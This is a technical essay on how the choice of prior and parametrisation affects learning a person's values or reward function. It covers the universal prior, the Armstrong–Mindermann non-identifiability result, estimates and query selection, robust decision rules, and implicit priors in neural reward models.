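The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print a description of it. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to base priors on program length. The *universal prior* gives a candidate value function $r$ the weight

$$2^{-K(r)},$$

so each additional bit halves it. No valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this as a way to respect both Occam, who preferred simple explanations, and Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation that fits.

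In a continuous family, the universal prior gives a fairly large weight to a horizon of exactly 10 years, which has a short program, and zero weight to a horizon whose decimals follow no rule, which has no finite program. The candidates with positive weight are countable, although every interval, however short, contains some of them. The prior therefore consists of weights on individual candidates and has no density.

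The universal prior has an advantage when a person's values are simple. Suppose a learner wants to know whether someone always chooses tea over coffee. Under a flat prior on the probability of choosing tea, the value 1 has probability zero, and it still has probability zero after a million choices of tea. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) considers a prior that puts half its weight on that value and spreads the rest evenly. After $n$ choices of tea and none of coffee, the probability that the person always chooses tea is then $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or 0.92 after ten. The universal prior gives positive probability to every value that a program can compute.

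### Hutter's invariance requirement

Hutter asks that a rule for choosing priors give the same prior whether we apply it directly in one coordinate or apply it in another and convert the result. Jeffreys's rule meets this requirement exactly, and *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* shows this for a coin of unknown bias. Van Fraassen's cubes illustrate how the rule of always choosing a flat prior fails it.

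Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of drawing a ball 1,000 times, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. One could assume that every number of black draws from 0 to 1,000 is equally probable, or that every sequence of black and white is. Under the first assumption, the probability of between 450 and 550 black draws is 0.10. Under the second it is 0.999, because far more sequences have about 500 black draws than have very few or very many. The second assumption also prevents learning. After 900 black draws in a row, half of the remaining possible sequences have white next, so the probability of white is still 0.50. A value learner that gave equal weight to every possible record of choices would likewise learn nothing about later choices from earlier ones.

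A related requirement is that a rule for choosing priors should give the same probabilities before and after possibilities are merged. Suppose a flat prior covers all weights on speed, price and comfort that sum to 1. If the assistant groups price and comfort together as "everything else", the weight $w$ on speed has density $2(1-w)$, and speed outweighs the rest with probability 0.25. Applying a flat prior directly to speed against everything else gives 0.50. Rathmanner and Hutter report a proof that no acceptable density avoids this problem for every way of merging.

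The universal prior meets both requirements approximately. A program for the discount factor becomes a program for the horizon when one appends instructions to compute $1/(1-g)$. If these instructions take $c$ bits, then

$$K(H)\le K(g)+c,$$

and a similar bound holds in the other direction. Changing coordinates therefore changes each weight by a factor of at most about $2^c$, whatever the person's horizon. The densities of the priors flat in $g$ and in $H$ have no such limit, since their ratio grows without bound as longer horizons are allowed. Merging works in a similar way. The total weight of all the detailed possibilities that fall into one group equals the weight of the group itself, up to a constant factor. In both cases the constant is small only if the conversion or grouping is simple to program.

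### Dependence on the programming language

Program length also depends on the computer or language. If a program of $c$ bits lets language $A$ run everything written in language $B$, the complexity of any object is at most $c$ bits higher in $A$ than in $B$. The weights under two languages therefore differ by at most a constant factor, which can be large. Hutter considers an additive constant of 100 reasonable. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, but it allows the weights to differ by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

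No single limit on the constant holds for all pairs of languages, because for any object, however complex, some universal computer can print it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a philosophical nuisance, because a language with such a program built in would be unnatural. They suggest calling a language natural if a short program in an agreed reference language can interpret it. They concede that there is no consensus on the reference language, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. This undercuts their description of the prior as completely objective. If one programmer designs a language around discount factors and another designs one around horizons, they are again choosing how to label the candidates, although their disagreement is now bounded.

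The constant has a limited effect on prediction. Hutter proves that the total expected error of predictions based on the universal prior, suitably measured, is at most $K\ln2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the process that produces the data. A change of language that adds 100 bits to $K$ raises this bound by about 69, however long the sequence. No program can compute $K$ exactly, so practical methods can only approximate the ideal these results describe.

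For value functions, data never reduce the factor by which the choice of language favours one candidate over another in the same equivalence class, because both predict the same choices. Unlike Jeffreys's rule, the universal prior does determine how weight is divided within a class. In the seaside example, a reward of 1 for each step that ends at the seaside probably has a shorter program than the shaped version with its 10 and −10. But the difference is a few bits, and a language with a built-in command for arrivals could reverse it.

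### Simplicity cannot separate values from errors

People make mistakes, so their behaviour reflects both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a preference for simple explanations can distinguish the two. They represent a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the learner knows $\pi$ completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation cannot help.

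Every reward function is compatible with a policy $\pi$, because a planner could ignore its input and always return $\pi$. For example, a commuter who catches the eight o'clock train every day except Monday, when she oversleeps, could have any reward function. One might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude explanations that rely on such a planner.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the commuter |
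|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but oversleeps on Mondays | Arriving on time | She wants to be punctual and sometimes fails |
| Ignores the reward and returns $\pi$ | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | She wants to oversleep on Mondays |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
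| Pursues the opposite of the reward, but oversleeps on Mondays | Arriving late | She wants to be late and succeeds only on Mondays |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate, and prove that they are close to the simplest explanation available. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function yields $\pi$, and a few more instructions turn $\pi$ into each degenerate pair. If these operations never add more than $c$ bits, then

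$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{any compatible pair})+c.$$

The universal prior can therefore favour the sensible explanation in the first row over a degenerate one by a factor of at most $2^c$. For the last row, the language only has to be able to negate both the planner and the reward function. The complexities of the first and last rows then differ by at most $c$, and either may be the simpler. If the learner had ruled out every pair except these two and gave the first probability $q$, its expected reward function would be $(2q-1)R$. It would then help the commuter arrive on time if the first pair had the shorter program, and make her late if the last pair did.

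The theorem assumes a language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could build the answer into the language by giving the sensible pair the program "0" and every other pair an enormous one. They also consider complexity measures that include running time and find that the problem remains, although for the pairs in the third and fourth rows the planner must be able to read the program that computes the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in others.

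They also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair determines how far the person falls short of their own aims in every situation, including how strongly an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate and, separately, for wine. The degenerate pairs imply errors that are zero everywhere or the same at every step. They add that judgements of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that philosophers and economists have long sought a simple method for separating values from mistakes without finding one.

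None of this proves the conjecture. If human behaviour really comes from something like goals and imperfect planning, a complex pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. The shortest program for $\pi$ would then contain the sensible pair, and each degenerate pair would be a slightly longer program built around it. A learner that kept only the shortest explanation would choose the sensible pair, but one that averaged over explanations would still give the degenerate pairs substantial weight if $c$ were small.

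One can also object that the argument would discredit simplicity in physics, where physicists rely on it with great success. Any history of the universe follows from an empty starting state and a law that lists every event, and this pair is nearly as simple as the simplest laws and initial conditions that generate the same history. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because correctly predicting every experiment gives physicists most of what they want from physics, whereas a learner that predicts every action of the commuter still has to decide whether to wake her on Monday.

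Examining how a person's brain reaches decisions might help identify their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling a bet at poker. She may want to win money and believe her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These reward functions are exact opposites. If her decision procedure computes odds from the cards, she presumably wants the money. But this inference depends on knowing what the variables in her procedure mean, and working that out for a brain also requires interpretation.

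They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that observation alone cannot supply. The Boltzmann model already contains one. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged, so requiring $\beta$ to be positive means assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards.

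It is an open question how many such assumptions are necessary. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and then learn the rest from them. In his pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too alike for this to work. For example, the influence of an irrelevant number on the price someone will pay closely resembles a taste. An algorithm that can't already distinguish biases from preferences treats a psychology paper only as more behaviour to predict. A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because the two are subject to different biases and a discrepancy between them may reveal a bias. This could reduce the number of assumptions, but it still requires assuming that people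 have the same values when they act as when they approve.

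## From prior to estimate, question and decision

Two learners who have the same prior and see the same choices will assign the same posterior probability to every set of candidate value functions, whatever coordinates they use. But most systems reduce the posterior to a single estimate, and some use it to choose their next question. Either step can make the result depend on the coordinates again.

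### One posterior, several estimates

Suppose a person chose tea over coffee in all three comparisons, and the prior is flat in $q$, the probability of choosing tea. With $\beta=1$, the reward gap between the drinks is $d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of choosing tea. The posterior density in $q$ is $4q^3$, which is highest at $q=1$, so the MAP estimate in this coordinate is an infinite reward gap. In the coordinate $d$, the same posterior has density $4q^4(1-q)$, which peaks at $q=0.8$, where the gap is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

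Means have a similar problem. The mean of $q$ is 0.8, which also converts to a gap of 1.39, but the mean of $d$ is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13=1.83$. The gap grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the strongest preferences raise its mean.

| Summary of the posterior | Chance of choosing tea | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the density in $q$ | 1 | infinite |
| Peak of the density in $d$ | 0.80 | 1.39 |
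| Mean of $q$ | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Median | 0.84 | 1.66 |
| Mean of $d$ | 0.86 | 1.83 |

The median is the same in both coordinates, as is the interval that leaves out 5% of the probability at each end, because relabelling keeps the candidates in order. The interval that collects the points of highest density depends on the coordinate. The 90% highest-density interval in $q$ runs from 0.56 to 1 and so includes an infinite gap, while the one in $d$ is finite. With several parameters, candidates no longer have a single order, and taking the median of each parameter separately can give different answers in different coordinates.

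The expected reward of each option is also invariant, and this determines which estimate a learner should use to maximise expected reward. Suppose tea costs €1.60 more than coffee, and a euro is worth 1 to this person on the same scale. Buying tea then has an expected advantage of $1.83-1.60=0.23$. A learner that estimates $q$ as 0.8 and converts this to a gap of 1.39 would buy coffee.

In *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors*, Cerquides (2021) proposes a MAP estimate that doesn't depend on coordinates. The method divides the posterior density by the square root of the Fisher information, which is the Jeffreys prior before normalisation, and takes the peak of the result. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio keeps its peak. For one distribution over a coin's bias, the correction moves the peak from about 0.045 to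 0.26. For the tea drinker, it gives $q=0.875$ and a gap of 1.95. But if the prior is the Jeffreys prior, dividing by it leaves only the likelihood, and after three choices of tea out of three the estimated gap is infinite again.

### The case for MAP estimates in 2011

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the posterior's peak is a better basis for action than its mean, because the mean averages over infinitely many rewards that are inconsistent with the demonstrations and so can lead to a policy that contradicts the expert's behaviour.

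Their example has five states in a row, with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the second always leads to the left end. The first action is best in every state, and the demonstrations always use it. The learner knows the three middle rewards and that the two end rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean still makes the learner choose the second action in the two leftmost states, while the MAP estimate gives the correct policy.

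The error starts with the prior, which gives both unknown rewards a mean of 0.5, so staying at the left end would earn an expected 0.5 at every step. The demonstrations didn't move the mean far enough, because the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes by the expert. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, since a policy that does best on average over the posterior can still do badly for a particular true reward.

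Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates in gridworlds, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. The table gives the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the expert's. They drew the true weights from the Gaussian prior.

| Grid and number of weights | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
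| 24×24, 144 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP estimate loses less than the posterior mean in seven of the eight comparisons. With the true prior, a correct model of the expert and an exact calculation, the mean should lose least on average. Its worse results therefore probably reflect imperfect sampling, chance (each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations), or a likelihood that assumes the expert makes errors when the expert was optimal. The MAP estimate did have a practical advantage, since Choi and Kim could compute it in their two largest problems, with 576 and 1,024 weights, where they give no results for the posterior mean. They looked for it only in the coordinates of the weights themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that a MAP estimate found in other coordinates would do as well.

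### Choosing the next question

A learner can choose questions by treating each answer as a cut through parameter space and asking whichever question removes the most volume. Suppose a person's horizon $H$ lies between 1 and 100, and they never choose by mistake. Asking whether they prefer one unit a year for ever or $X$ units at once reveals whether $H$ exceeds $X$. The learner halves the remaining interval of $H$ by setting $X=50.5$, the interval of $\log H$ by setting $X=10$, and the interval of the discount factor $g$ by setting $X\approx2$.

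The best-known method called *volume removal* avoids this dependence, despite its name. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give the candidates a probability distribution and measure volume with it. As *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) explains, the learner updates a belief about the candidates and doesn't eliminate any of them. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the quantity to be maximised as the average of

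$$1-P(\text{answer}\mid r)$$

over candidates $r$ and possible answers. An average under a fixed prior doesn't change with the labels. A learner whose prior is flat in $H$ will ask about 50.5 units even if it stores $g$. Coordinates matter only through the choice of prior, although some useful properties of a prior also depend on them. Sadigh and colleagues use distributions that are *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. The prior that is flat in $\log H$ has this property in the coordinate $\log H$ but not in $H$.

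Literal cutting is still used for neural network rewards. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove every parameter setting that disagrees with a batch of answers. They ask only about pairs of trajectories on which some surviving candidates disagree, a condition that does not depend on volume. However, they find these pairs by sampling from the surviving region, which requires a distribution over it. They also prove that a single false answer permanently eliminates the true reward. They therefore assume that up to a given share of each batch may be wrong and cut more cautiously.

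Bıyık and colleagues discovered another fault in volume removal. It gives its highest possible score to a question with identical options. Every candidate assigns each answer to such a question probability 1/2, so the score is 1/2. A question also scores 1/2 if half the candidates assign probability 1 to one answer and half to the other, though the learner gains far more from it. Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for a person to choose between. A robot with a uniform prior over speeds up to 10 metres per second might ask whether to move at 4.9 or 5.1.

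Bıyık and colleagues instead maximise the *information gain*,

$$\text{Ent}(\text{answer})-E_r\big[\text{Ent}(\text{answer}\mid r)\big],$$

where $\text{Ent}$ is entropy. The first term is high when the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is low when the person can answer confidently. The two questions in the example above now score 0 bits and 1 bit. Both terms concern a finite list of answers, so they need no reference measure and don't depend on the coordinates. Bıyık and colleagues also stop asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost, and this rule is invariant too. A rule that stops when the entropy of the posterior density falls below some threshold would not be.

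*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found in simulations and a user study that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. They gave fewer wrong answers to the information gain questions, especially early on.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

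Information gain counts every distinction between candidates, whether or not it affects a decision. Suppose an assistant will face only one decision, between one unit a year for ever and five units at once. Under a prior flat in $H$, asking about 50.5 units provides 1 bit. Asking about 5 units provides only 0.24 bits, because the assistant is already 96% sure of the answer, but it settles the decision, which the 1-bit question may not do.

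Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer state which differences matter. The designer supplies a measure $f(r,r')$ of how alike two rewards are, and the learner picks the question $Q$ that maximises

$$E_{\text{answer}}\Big[E_{r,r'}\,f(r,r')\Big],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the posterior after the answer. Once all remaining candidates behave alike, no further question helps, even if their parameters still differ. Replacing $f$ with the logarithm of the posterior density gives information gain as a special case.

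Ellis and colleagues tried three measures of similarity between two rewards: whether they predict the same answers, whether they give a set of trajectories similar Boltzmann probabilities, and their EPIC distance. In each of three tasks, the learner asked questions in one setting and used the learned reward in another. The first task was synthetic, and its reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting. In the second, a robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted a spoon, and the learned reward then had to work for a different model of arm. The third used comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary questions to learn a standard of writing quality for a forum about philosophy. The new method beat information gain in all three tasks, though the measure that matched the evaluation didn't always do best. In the writing task, the measure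 based on predicted answers did best even when the evaluation used Boltzmann probabilities.

All the answers came from a simulated Boltzmann chooser, adjusted so that about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. The results therefore show what the learner gains from better questions if the model of the person is right. The method also needs examples that represent the setting where the learner will use the reward. When the designer knows that setting, choosing questions to suit it is better than treating every parameter as equally important. The method still depends on the original prior, which Ellis and colleagues describe as uninformative over the parameters.

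A method that focuses on behaviour can still depend on the parametrisation. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier method by Wilde, Kulić and Smith, which searches for two rewards with high posterior density, each of whose best trajectory scores very badly under the other. The person then chooses between the two trajectories. The method selects the pair of rewards that maximises the product of the loss and the two densities, so a change of coordinates can change which trajectories the person compares.

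The risk-aware method of Brown and colleagues depends on coordinates through the robot's current policy, which is the best one for the MAP reward. For each state, the method samples rewards from the posterior, calculates how much the current policy would lose under each, and takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th. The robot then asks for help in the state where this percentile is highest. For a fixed policy, the losses and their percentiles are invariant. Brown and colleagues point out that the method works for any policy, so using the best policy for the posterior mean reward would remove the dependence.

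### How quickly data outweigh the prior

For a single pair of options, the three standard priors soon give similar predictions. The table shows the chance of choosing tea next time.

| Choices of tea | Flat in $q$ | Jeffreys | Flat in $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 1 in the limit |
| 7 of 10 | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.700 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.696 | 0.698 | 0.700 |

Each prior acts like a fixed number of imaginary choices added to the $n$ real ones, so the differences between the resulting estimates shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The posterior's standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. After ten real choices, the largest difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. After a hundred, it is less than a tenth, and the learner's remaining uncertainty matters much more than which of these priors it started with.

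Two priors can converge in their predictions without converging in their estimates of reward. If the person chooses tea 100 times out of 100, the predicted chance of tea is 0.990 under the prior flat in $q$ and 0.995 under the Jeffreys prior, but the mean reward gap is 5.2 under the first and 6.6 under the second. After three choices out of three, the two means were 1.8 and 3.1. As the unanimous record grows, the difference between them approaches $\ln 4$, about 1.39. A learner might well get unanimous answers about food and poison, and would then know which the person prefers but not how strongly. It would learn more by offering something extra with the option the person rejects until the answers vary.

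### Directions the data never reach

More data don't help if some differences between candidates have no effect on the data. Let $u$ stand for everything that affects the likelihood and $v$ for everything else. Since $p(D\mid u,v)=p(D\mid u)$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(u,v\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid u)\,p(u)}{p(D)}\;p(v\mid u)=p(u\mid D)\,p(v\mid u).$$

Dividing both sides by $p(u\mid D)$ leaves

$$p(v\mid u,D)=p(v\mid u).$$

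The distribution of $v$ given $u$ therefore stays the same as in the prior, however many choices the learner observes. The overall distribution of $v$ may change if $v$ and $u$ are related in the prior, but only because the learner has found out more about $u$.

This can happen through redistribution over successor states. Suppose a traveller's train is late half the time. On a scale where taking the bus is worth 0, arriving on time is worth $x$ and arriving late is worth $y$, with $0\le y\le x$. Thousands of choices have shown that boarding the train is worth 3, so $x+y=6$. They give no other information about $x$ and $y$, so $x$ could be anywhere from 3 to 6.

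The traveller moves to a town where trains run on time nine times out of ten. Boarding is now worth

$$0.9x+0.1(6-x)=0.6+0.8x.$$

The alternative is a taxi, which the assistant knows from earlier choices to be worth 4. One programmer stores $x$ and gives it a flat prior for any given average of $x$ and $y$. The mean of $x$ is then 4.5, the train's expected worth is 4.20, and the assistant books the train. Another programmer stores $y/x$, the share of an arrival's worth that remains when the train is late, and gives it a flat prior between 0 and 1. The mean of $x$ is then $6\ln2=4.16$, the train's expected worth is 3.93, and the assistant calls the taxi.

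Before the move, the two assistants predicted the traveller's choices equally well, and no test on those choices could have shown that the assistants would later disagree. Choices made in the new town would be informative because they depend on a different mixture of $x$ and $y$.

### Sets of priors

An assistant could keep both priors and report that the train is worth between 3.93 and 4.20. Reporting the range discloses the disagreement between the priors, but it doesn't determine a decision, because the taxi's value lies inside the range. The assistant must then ask the traveller, follow a default, or adopt a further rule for choosing.

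The range grows as more priors are added to the set. If every prior over $x$ is allowed, the train's value can be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.4, and further choices in the old town never narrow this range.

Even where data could separate the candidates, a large enough set never narrows. The earlier priors flat in $H^k$, which allowed any probability of a horizon above 50, are an example. After the learner finds out that $H$ exceeds 10, this probability becomes

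$$\frac{100^k-50^k}{100^k-10^k},$$

which can still be anything between 0 and 1, depending on $k$. The reason is general. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and if the prior odds can be any positive number, so can the product. Only evidence that rules out one side completely would help.

Smaller sets of priors do give narrower predictions as data accumulate. One such set contains every prior for $q$ that is equivalent to two imaginary choices, divided between tea and coffee in any proportion. Before any data, the predicted chance of tea ranges from 0 to 1. After seven choices of tea in ten it lies between 0.58 and 0.75, and after 70 in 100 between 0.69 and 0.71. The set represents initial ignorance well, but somebody has to decide on two imaginary choices rather than 20. With 20, the range after ten comparisons would be 0.23 to 0.90. Using a set of priors therefore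 replaces the arbitrary choice of a single distribution with an arbitrary choice of the set's limits. This is an improvement if every prior in the set leads to the same decision, as will often be the case for well-tested questions.

### Worst cases and regret

A learner can avoid assigning weights to the candidates by considering only the least favourable one. One such rule maximises the lowest possible reward. Another, *minimax regret*, minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is the difference between the reward of the best option under a candidate and the reward of the option chosen. Neither rule depends on the parametrisation, because the minimum and maximum of a function over a set are the same in all coordinates.

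For the traveller in the new town, the two rules disagree:

| Rule | Train | Taxi | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward, flat in $x$ | 4.20 | 4 | train |
| Highest expected reward, flat in $y/x$ | 3.93 | 4 | taxi |
| Highest worst-case reward | 3.0 | 4 | taxi |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.0 | 1.4 | train |

The train's largest regret is 1, which occurs when $x=3$ and the taxi would have been better. The taxi's largest regret occurs when $x=6$ and the train is worth 5.4. Both rules depend on the limits of the family. If the assistant could rule out values of $x$ below 4.3, the train would be better under every remaining candidate. Like averaging, both rules also need a common scale, because they compare rewards or losses under different candidates.

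The worst-case rule is also equivalent to using a particular prior. *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions* (Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues, 2019) uses a classical result that the policy with the best worst case maximises expected reward under the *least favourable prior*, the prior that makes the highest achievable expected reward as low as possible. In its example, an agent picks a whole-number position from 0 to 20 and loses the squared distance to a hidden goal, which is at 0 or at one of the ten positions from 11 to 20. The paper reports that a uniform prior leads to position 16 and the worst-case rule to position 11, but the losses it states imply 14 and 10. The least favourable prior puts half its weight on 0 and half on 20, which nobody would hold as a belief about where the goal is.

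They find such priors by repeatedly adjusting the policy against the average of past priors, and the prior against the average of past policies. Adjusting each against only the latest version of the other can lead to an endless cycle, here between positions 0 and 20. They also tested the method on agents crossing a plane with nine zones, any one of which might carry a reward or a penalty. For a simple moving point, the method found the policy with the best worst case. The least favourable prior put most of its weight on penalties in the corner and centre zones, forming a barrier. Neither their method nor the comparison method solved the task with a simulated car.

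### Stated rewards and risk-averse planning

Sometimes a person writes down a reward function instead of showing what they want through choices. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written function as evidence about the true one. The designer presumably tried it in some training environment and kept it because the resulting behaviour was good there. As Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, summarise the model, the probability of writing weights $\tilde\theta$ when the true weights are $\theta$ is

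$$p(\tilde\theta\mid\theta)\propto e^{\theta\cdot F(\tilde\theta)}.$$

Here $F(\tilde\theta)$ lists how much of each feature the agent would encounter in the training environment when it optimises $\tilde\theta$.

Suppose someone designs a reward for a delivery robot and tests it only on streets without flower beds. The amount of flower bed in $F(\tilde\theta)$ is then zero for every $\tilde\theta$, so the true weight on flower beds has no effect on the likelihood. The model correctly doesn't treat the omission of flower beds from the reward as evidence that the designer is indifferent to them, but its estimate of their weight then depends on the prior.

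A risk-averse planner gives extra weight to the bad possibilities. For example, the harm from driving over a flower bed might be anything from 0.01 to 10 units, while the shortcut across it saves 3 units.

| Estimate of the harm | Prior flat in the harm | Prior flat in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 95th percentile | 9.5 | 7.1 |

A planner that uses the mean avoids the bed under one prior and crosses it under the other, while one that uses the 95th percentile avoids it under both. Using the 95th percentile makes the choice of coordinates matter less here because both priors have the same upper limit and their high percentiles lie close to it, but it makes the planner more sensitive to that limit. The cautious planner would also give up a shortcut worth 7 units when the expected harm was only 1.4, and a robot that treated every unfamiliar surface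 this way might never complete a delivery.

### Combining sources that disagree

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a learner with two conflicting rewards from different sources. Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. A Bayesian update would multiply the two likelihoods, which is right only if both models of Alice are right. If one source puts a weight at 0 and the other puts it at 10, each with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, the product is centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The learner becomes more confident than it would be from either source alone, but in a value that is almost impossible according to both.

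They therefore want the learner to retreat to a broader distribution, and suggest that it should cover the trade-offs between the two sources. In one of their examples, an assistant can book Alice any of four flights. One source gives money one-ninth of the weight of time, and the other gives it nine times the weight. Every flight is best for some trade-off in between, but the probability of each depends on how one spreads the weight:

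| Flight | Flat in the share of weight on money | Flat in the ratio of money to time | Flat in the logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| $2, 5 hours | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| $6, 2 hours | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| $9, 1 hour | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

They recommend that the assistant ask Alice before booking. This recommendation requires only that the distribution give some weight to every flight, as all three distributions do.

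When the agent must act before it can ask, Krasheninnikov and colleagues mix behaviours instead of weights. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, draws a random proportion, simulates trajectories from the two input rewards in that proportion, and infers a single reward from the mixture. Repeating this produces a distribution over rewards. They prove that acting on any reward in this distribution gives a true expected return at least as high as acting on the worse of the two input rewards.

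Mixing behaviours instead of rewards reduces the effect of units. Suppose one source gives cake a reward of 0.1 and toast nothing, while the other gives toast a reward of 1 and cake nothing. If the learner mixes the rewards with a flat prior on the proportion, cake has the higher combined reward only 9% of the time. If it mixes trajectories evenly, cake and toast appear equally often. The proportion still needs a prior, but the meaning of a share of trajectories doesn't depend on the size of either reward.

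Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested seven ways of combining rewards in a simulated kitchen. Flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step is reversible. The planner penalised actions that left the agent unable to pursue rewards it considered possible. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the ideal behaviour was to make dough and wait. The methods that mix behaviours most reliably produced this behaviour when the two rewards differed greatly in size, though they sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

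A broader distribution was not always better. In one test, both sources gave cake a positive reward, but a Gaussian combination with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71 gave a 22% chance that cake was bad. With this combination the agent made no cake, whereas every other method led it to make some. In another test, both sources strongly favoured either cake or toast and mildly favoured pasta. Distributions that allowed for errors in each weight separately led the agent to save the flour in case Alice wanted pasta, whereas the basic version of Multitask Inverse Reward Design led it to make dough. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count saving the flour as a success for robustness but a failure to use what both sources agree on.

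How broad the distribution over rewards should be also depends on where the agent will act. If the agent acts in the kitchen where the sources learned their rewards, a distribution is good enough if it leads to the right behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that the distribution has to contain the true reward itself when the agent acts in a different kitchen.

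## Neural reward models and the priors built into them

Developers of neural reward models rarely state a prior over reward functions. They choose an architecture, starting values for the weights, perhaps a penalty on large weights, and a training procedure. Many reward functions usually fit the same data, and these choices determine which one the network learns, as a prior would for a Bayesian learner.

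### One slope from two weights

Suppose a person's reward for a hotel is proportional to its rating $x$, so $r(x)=mx$. One programmer stores the slope $m$ as a single weight. Another builds a two-layer network that multiplies $x$ by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so $m=ab$. Both models can represent every slope, and both programmers give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

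The second programmer's two-layer network gives the slope a prior density of $K_0(|m|)/\pi$, where $K_0$ is a Bessel function that is infinite at zero and falls off roughly exponentially. This prior has the same mean and variance as the first programmer's Gaussian, but it gives more probability both to slopes near zero and to very large ones.

| Model | Probability that $m$ is between −0.1 and 0.1 | Probability that $m$ is beyond ±3 |
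|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Two weights | 0.22 | 0.020 |

Most developers minimise the negative log-likelihood plus a penalty on the weights instead of computing a posterior. As *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a penalty on squared weights, known as *weight decay*, gives the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, and a penalty on their absolute values gives the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior. For the two-layer network, weight decay adds $(a^2+b^2)/2$. The smallest penalty for a slope $m$ is $|m|$, reached when both weights are $\sqrt{|m|}$ in size. The second programmer's Gaussian penalty on the weights is therefore a Laplacian penalty on the slope.

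Suppose the person chooses between hotels whose ratings differ by 1 and always takes the higher-rated one. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, the estimated slopes are:

| Choices, all for the higher-rated hotel | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.20 |

The two-layer network ignores the first choice altogether, yet after ten choices it infers the stronger preference.

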